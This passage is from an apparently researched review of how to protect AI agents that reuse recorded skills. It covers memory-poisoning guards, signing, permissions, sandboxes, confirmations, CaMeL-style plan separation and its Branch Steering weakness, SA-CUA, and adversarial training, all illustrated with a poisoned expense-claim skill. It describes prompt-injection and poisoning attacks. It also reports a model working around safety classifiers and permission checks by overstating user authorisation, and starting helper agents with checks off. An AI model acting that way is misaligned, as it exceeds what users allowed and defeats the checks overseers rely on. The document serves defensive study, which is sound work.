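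Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, tested a broader set of gates on teams of agents with private and shared memories. The guard checks an entry when an agent writes it, retrieves it, moves it into shared memory or reuses another agent's entry. It calculates a risk score

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈

Each r on the right is a warning sign scored from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1. The entry's source and the agents that have handled it account for 0.44 of the total weight. Most of the other signs concern its wording, such as a claim that someone has already validated it. A score of 0.34 is enough to keep an entry out of shared memory. A private entry's score triggers quarantine only if it reaches 0.50 and the entry's origin also looks doubtful.

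In one test, agents with all four gates succeeded on 88.4% of tasks, compared with 65.0% when the guard checked entries only at retrieval. In another test, removing the gate on sharing lowered success the most, from 73.6% to 60.0%. This supports a stricter check when one user's material is shared with many.

However, the guard's trust ratings for entries were based partly on the benchmark's own answer key. Without that feedback, success in the first test fell to 67.7%, and a company seldom has an answer key for its daily work. The guard also needs accurate records of where each entry came from. Even with the guard, agents using one model succeeded on only 33.3% of tasks when attacked through tools. When there was no attack, the guard changed success rates by −1.5 to +7.0 points, so it did little harm to ordinary work. All these tests used agents' memories, and a recorded skill could behave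 differently.

### Signing and approval

A digital signature lets a colleague's computer confirm who issued a skill and that nobody has changed the file since. *Work2Skill* already saves a digital fingerprint of each skill, which can reveal a later edit if the fingerprint is stored safely. Signing would help if someone altered an expenses skill in a shared folder, but not if the hostile step entered during the recording, because the employee would then sign the poisoned version herself. Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish authentic provenance from trustworthy provenance.

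A signature also doesn't cover web pages that the skill links to, and AIR's test skill changed through such a page after its checks. A signature would have revealed the Paperclip skills as copies only to users who looked at the publisher's name. Chen and colleagues propose that a skill's history should also include the records for and against each change, the groups that contributed those records, the model version and the exact edit. They haven't tested whether this information helps reviewers make better decisions.

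When an organisation has to approve a skill, an administrator can settle questions that the text leaves open, such as who owns a backup server, or add the spending limit that the recording didn't show. However, Anthropic's guide to custom skills doesn't describe any security review that a recorded skill must pass before its owner shares it.

An approver also has to judge usefulness and safety separately. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner on 232 skills from a benchmark and found no significant relationship between a skill's risk score and how much it helped. The scanner marked eight skills "do not install". Language models reviewed these in three separate readings, and each reading found the same single real concern, a security-testing skill with powers its task didn't need. The paper recommends that a certificate of usefulness list the scan result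 separately.

Approving skills one at a time can also miss risks that arise when skills are combined, a problem that *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) addresses. For example, two skills might each pass a scan, but one summarises bank statements and the other posts every new summary to a channel that outsiders can read. Chen and colleagues also recommend releasing skills to a few users first and keeping earlier versions, but both ideas remain untested for recorded skills.

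### Repairing what is already stored

If these checks fail, someone has to remove the bad material without losing the good. *MemSecBench*, by Chen, Xie and colleagues, tested this by giving agents with successfully poisoned memories a general clean-up request that didn't identify the bad entry.

On average, the agents removed or neutralised the hostile content in 86.3% of cases, kept all the memories they needed in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. So in about 30% of cases, the agent got rid of the attack but also damaged something useful. An expenses assistant, for example, could delete a supplier's correct bank details along with the false ones.

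The success rate for doing both ranged from 21.2% to 93.3% across the 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. With GPT-5.5 as the model and A-MEM as the memory system, the OpenClaw agent succeeded in 93.3% of cases and the Hermes agent in 24.0%. The researchers ran each case only once per combination and used a judge model that agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time, but neither limitation could plausibly explain such a large gap.

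Skills should be easier to repair than memories, because a user can edit the file or restore an earlier version. But to choose the right version, the user has to know when the malicious step appeared, and restoring that version also discards any legitimate improvements made since. Colleagues who installed the skill may still have the poisoned copy. A system that keeps learning could also relearn the malicious step from old records.

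## Which limits help while a skill runs?

A skill that passed every check before it was saved can still lead the agent to a receipt containing malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives two conditions for a successful prompt injection: the agent can read material from outside the user's trusted sources, and it can take actions that could harm the user. An expense claim meets both, since the agent reads a supplier's file and then submits a request for money. Some limits restrict what the agent can access and do, while others make it harder for the material it reads to change its actions.

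### Permission for apps and websites

Claude asks before it uses each app on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. Users can also block apps, and Anthropic blocks some by default, including trading and cryptocurrency platforms.

Blocking an app doesn't always stop Claude from opening it. If Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Opening the link could cause harm by itself, for example if it approves a request.

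OpenAI's agent also works only in apps that the user allows. OpenAI's *Computer Use* describes an "Always allow" option that skips the permission prompt in future tasks. Someone who files a claim every month has an obvious reason to choose it, but the agent then stops asking for permission during routine runs, which people tend not to watch.

Some of OpenAI's limits don't depend on the user's choices. The agent can't operate terminal apps, where people type commands, or Codex itself, because doing so could bypass OpenAI's security policies. It also can't log in as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts.

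OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes finer controls for companies. An administrator can block all websites by default, allow the ones employees need, and allow or block uploads on each site separately. If two rules conflict, the block applies, and employees can't override it. Administrators can also stop employees from saving "Always allow" approvals.

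These rules apply to a whole site, so an administrator can't use them to allow the claim form on the expenses site but block a page on the same site where suppliers leave comments.

### What a sandbox covers

Cowork runs tasks on Anthropic's servers, in an environment that lasts for one session and can't reach the user's home or company network. Codex has a sandbox for commands and file changes. OpenAI explains that the user then relies on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions. This helps against a script hidden in a shared skill, because the script can reach only what the sandbox allows.

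A sandbox gives much less protection when an agent acts by clicking. Anthropic warns that in computer use Claude acts on the screen directly, "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools", and that no sandbox separates it from the user's applications. Cowork's other tools check permissions for file operations and run code in isolation. Once a user has approved an email program, Anthropic's guides describe no equivalent check on each click inside it. The remaining protection comes from the model's training, a system that scans for signs of prompt injection, and the user, if they are watching.

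Claude first tries a connector (a direct link to a service such as Gmail), then a browser, and uses the screen only as a last resort. But people often record a task because the software has no connector, so recorded skills may need the screen more than most tasks do.

Isolation also doesn't limit what Claude can do with the access a user has given it, so an email sent from an isolated session still reaches its recipient.

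### Asking before an action

Cowork has three approval settings. Under "Manually approve", the user decides. Under "Automatically approve", Claude reviews each action and blocks any it considers unsafe. Under "Skip all approvals", nothing checks its actions, although Claude still asks before it permanently deletes files. Anthropic recommends manual approval for anything hard to undo, such as sending a message or making a purchase. It also advises against scheduling such tasks to run while the user is away.

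OpenAI's agent may ask before it does something sensitive or disruptive. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, permission to use a website in ChatGPT Work's cloud browser doesn't cover consequential actions, which need a separate confirmation. This division is sensible for an expense claim, because submitting the form can do harm, unlike opening it.

A confirmation works only if the person reads it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) argues that repeated prompts lead people to approve requests without checking them. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its sandbox, which lets the agent do low-risk work without asking each time. People will probably pay more attention to one question just before "Submit" than to 20 questions along the way.

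An approval request can also be wrong, because an agent that has accepted false data, as in the attacks Choi and colleagues studied, may repeat the false figure in the request. An employee who remembers paying £86.40 for her ticket might notice the error, but a manager approving 40 claims probably wouldn't.

Some evidence suggests that a model can get around permission checks without any attacker. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases during internal use in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Still, a check that the agent can switch off protects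 less than one outside its control.

### Checking the result of each step

Li and colleagues' agent corrects itself with a verifier, which checks each step, and a backtracker, which undoes failed ones. To help the verifier, the team added the expected result to each instruction, so "click the Start icon" became an instruction to click it and open the Start menu. Five of the 20 test tasks needed at least one retry. In two of these, a wrong action had changed the screen enough that the agent had to undo it before trying again. After a few failed recoveries, the agent stops or asks a person for help.

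The verifier and backtracker make the agent more reliable, but they aren't security measures by themselves. The verifier checks whether a step had its expected effect, not whether the step was authorised. Suppose a poisoned skill includes a step that emails every receipt to a stranger, with "Message sent" as the expected result. The verifier would pass that step when those words appeared, and if the email failed, the backtracker would help the agent try again.

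The verifier also checks for success using the screen, which an attacker may control, so a forged message could pass the check. Li and colleagues did not run any tests with an attacker.

Step checks can still prevent some harm. If a page shifts, whether by accident or because of an attack, and the agent clicks "Delete draft" by mistake, the next screenshot will probably show the error. The agent can then recover if the action is reversible.

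### Separating the plan from what the agent reads

A stronger approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work between two models. A planner receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes the whole plan as a short program. A second, quarantined model extracts the values the plan needs from emails, web pages and documents, but it can't use tools.

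An interpreter runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of the system, explains that the interpreter tags each extracted value and checks security policies before it calls a tool. A policy might let a receipt go to the expenses site but not to an unknown email address.

This design provides control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) defines for agents as keeping execution within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. A hostile sentence in a receipt can't make the agent send an unplanned email, because the model that reads the receipt can't add steps to the plan. The sentence can still supply a false total to a step already in the plan, and CaMeL's policies are meant to limit the damage from such false data.

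The design is harder to apply to computer use because an agent normally looks at the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a plan in advance for all the screens it expects the agent to meet. While the plan runs, the quarantined model describes the current screen, and a check compares that description with a condition in the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter then follows the matching branch.

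The plans averaged 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five tool calls and four branches for a benchmark of text-based tools. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

The guarantee still holds when an agent operates a screen, so a web page can't introduce an action that the planner didn't write. The policies work less well there because a click at a certain position could submit a form or delete one, whereas an instruction to send an email has a clear meaning. Foerster and colleagues therefore left the policies out of their tests.

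This leaves a weakness called Branch Steering, in which a misleading screen pushes the agent into a branch of the plan that suits the attacker. In one test, an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice took the agent to a website the attacker controlled. Neither of two extra defences stopped every attack. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying structure, and the other asked another model for a second opinion. Broader settings also interfered with legitimate work.

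The protection reduces capability more than the paper's summary suggests. Foerster and colleagues report that the protected agent keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Of the 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection, the protected agent completed 62 (57%) when it had five attempts at each, but only 31 (28.4%) when it had one.

The reported 19% improvement for a small model has a similar problem, because it comes from three protected attempts at each task. Of the 339 tasks that the benchmark could score automatically, the small model completed 51 in a single protected attempt and 60 without protection. Extra attempts may be fine for drafting a slide, but an agent should not submit several expense claims to get one right.

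A recorded skill might reduce this loss. The planner does worse on vague requests because it has to prepare for many possible starting screens, and a skill would describe the screens it is likely to encounter. But the planner would presumably have to treat the skill as trusted information. If someone had poisoned the skill, the hostile step would become part of the plan, and control-flow integrity wouldn't remove it. The team didn't test saved skills.

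### Letting the planner see part of the screen

Seip and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost capability with a system called SA-CUA. Its planner does receive screenshots, but software first masks everything except the parts considered trustworthy, such as an application's own menus. A model writes the unmasking rules from an accessibility tree with its text removed, so hostile wording can't influence them. The rules are meant to keep anything that someone other than the site's operator could change masked, and the agent can't click or type in a masked area.

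A quarantined model can read the hidden parts and return a value in a fixed format, such as a date or an email address. The planner gets only a placeholder. It can pass the placeholder on to the user, but the value must pass a check called endorsement before the planner can use it in a consequential action. A component that hasn't seen the value uses a trusted source to determine what it should be, and ordinary code checks that the two match. If the task is to send a report to a colleague, the address has to match the one in the user's contact book. An attacker can make this check fail but can't choose a value that passes.

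The team compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with the CaMeL-based agent, using GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner in all three. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| Tasks | Unprotected | CaMeL-based | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 that don't require reading the hostile text | 97.6% (7.1%) | 73.8% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| 65 where the hostile text poses as a necessary step | 98.5% (38.5%) | 27.7% (0%) | 81.5% (0%) |
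| 78 where a false value replaces the right one | 60.3% (38.5%) | 29.5% (0%) | 69.2% (0%) |
| 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks, no attack | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| 99 ordinary web tasks, no attack | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

SA-CUA did much better than the CaMeL-based agent, although Seip and colleagues ran both in their own set-up, and CaMeL's developers might have got better results from the CaMeL-based one. SA-CUA still completed only about half as many ordinary web tasks as the unprotected agent. Some of that loss seems unavoidable. For example, an agent asked to buy a laptop with a certain feature may find the feature mentioned only in the seller's description, which it has no independent way to check.

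The masking is also too broad. On 160 hand-labelled screens, the rules revealed no untrusted free text, but even those written by the better of two models hid about 62% of the trusted items. SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching.

SA-CUA's guarantee holds only if the user lists trusted websites and contacts in advance and nobody has hacked them. In the tests, the team also accepted GitHub as a reference source, even though outsiders write much of what is on it. SA-CUA protects the agent from manipulation but doesn't keep information confidential, so the agent could still post a private detail in public by mistake.

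Seip and colleagues also gave ten of their harder attack tasks to Claude models with Anthropic's normal safeguards. Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and still completed all ten tasks, which is encouraging. But with only ten attempts, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Two attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, which each time sent a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague.

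### Training a model to resist injection

Training changes how a model responds to hostile text it has already read. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack other models while those models learned to resist the attacks and still complete their tasks. When GPT-Red and human testers both attacked GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of what OpenAI calls GPT-Red's direct injections, with no loss of ordinary capability. But it had trained on attacks from the same source, and text planted on a web page is an indirect injection. OpenAI reports scores above 97% on several indirect tests involving browsing and developer tools, which is good but well below the 99.95% success rate on direct injections.

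Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, trained a much smaller web agent inside a simulation, where a model predicts what each page will look like after the agent acts. Another model writes practice tasks. Apart from a penalty for repetition, its reward for a task is

q(p) = 1 − 2|p − ½|

where p is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds. The reward is 1 when the agent succeeds half the time, and 0 when it always or never succeeds, so the tasks should get harder as the agent improves.

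After this practice, training adds an adversary that inserts one hostile notice into a task. The adversary earns a reward only if the agent completed the same task without the notice and fails with it, so it gets no credit for the agent's ordinary mistakes. The agent trains on new attacks, earlier attacks and clean tasks.

The team tested the agent on 150 form-filling tasks, with some fields it had to leave alone and buttons it must not press. These tasks are fairly similar to filling in an expense claim. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

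| Condition | Before training | After practice tasks | After training with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.9% | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| Adversaries from the training | 48.1% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Kimi-K3, which took no part in training | 23.0% | Not reported | 30.7% |

About two-thirds of the improvement against the training adversaries came before the agent had seen any hostile notices, because it had become better at filling in forms. Most of the gain also carried over to Kimi-K3, a far more capable attacker, but the trained agent still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks that Kimi-K3 interfered with.

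The team tested attacks only in the simulation, where another model judged success. In a real browser, it tested only the versions trained on practice tasks, whose success rate without attacks rose from 25.6% to 44.4%. The study measured completed tasks, so a failure might mean that the agent obeyed the notice or just that it ran out of steps.

Training can be combined with safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that scan incoming text. In older browser tests by Anthropic, an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. It succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the company's earlier safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Training and scanning don't give the kind of guarantee that plan separation does, but they also don't require the agent to give up half its work.

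### Applying the limits to an expense claim

Suppose the employee's expenses skill fetches a receipt from her email program and submits it on the expenses site. The receipt contains a false total and a hidden instruction to email a copy to an outside address.

| Limit | What it would block | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for each app, and blocklists | The use of other apps, such as a banking program | The email, because the skill needs the email program to fetch the receipt |
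| Website and upload rules | Uploading the receipt to a stranger's website | The email and the false total |
| Sandbox | Access by a script in the skill to files outside the sandbox | Anything the agent does by clicking in real applications |
| Confirmation before sending or submitting | The email or the claim, if she notices the problem | A plausible false total, or approval out of habit |
| Checks after each step | Further damage from a misplaced click, if the result is visible and reversible | An email that sends correctly, and a false total that the form accepts |
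| CaMeL-style plan separation | The email, because it isn't in the plan | The false total, and misleading screens that select the wrong branch |
| SA-CUA | The email, and a total that fails a check against a trusted source | A claim the agent can't complete because nothing trusted confirms the total |
| Training against injection | Most attempts to make the agent send the email | Attacks that still succeed, and false data that contains no instruction |

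The total is a problem even for SA-CUA. If the employee includes £86.40 in her request, the software can compare that figure with the receipt. If she only asks the agent to claim for her train ticket, the software may have no figure to compare. SA-CUA can also reveal short items such as prices to the planner, on the grounds that they are too limited to contain an instruction, but a price can still be false.

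If the hostile email step were in the skill itself, plan separation would probably no longer block it. SA-CUA might also fail to block the step if it treated the skill as part of the user's instructions and trusted the address in it. Website rules and sandboxes would work as before because they don't depend on where an instruction came from. A confirmation would still give the employee a chance to stop the email.

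The wrong cost centre would get past nearly all of these limits. Even if the skill always enters 4410, the agent is still using an approved app, following the user's own procedure and seeing the result it expects. The employee might catch the mistake when the agent asks her to confirm the claim, but only if the request shows the cost centre and she remembers which project the trip was for.
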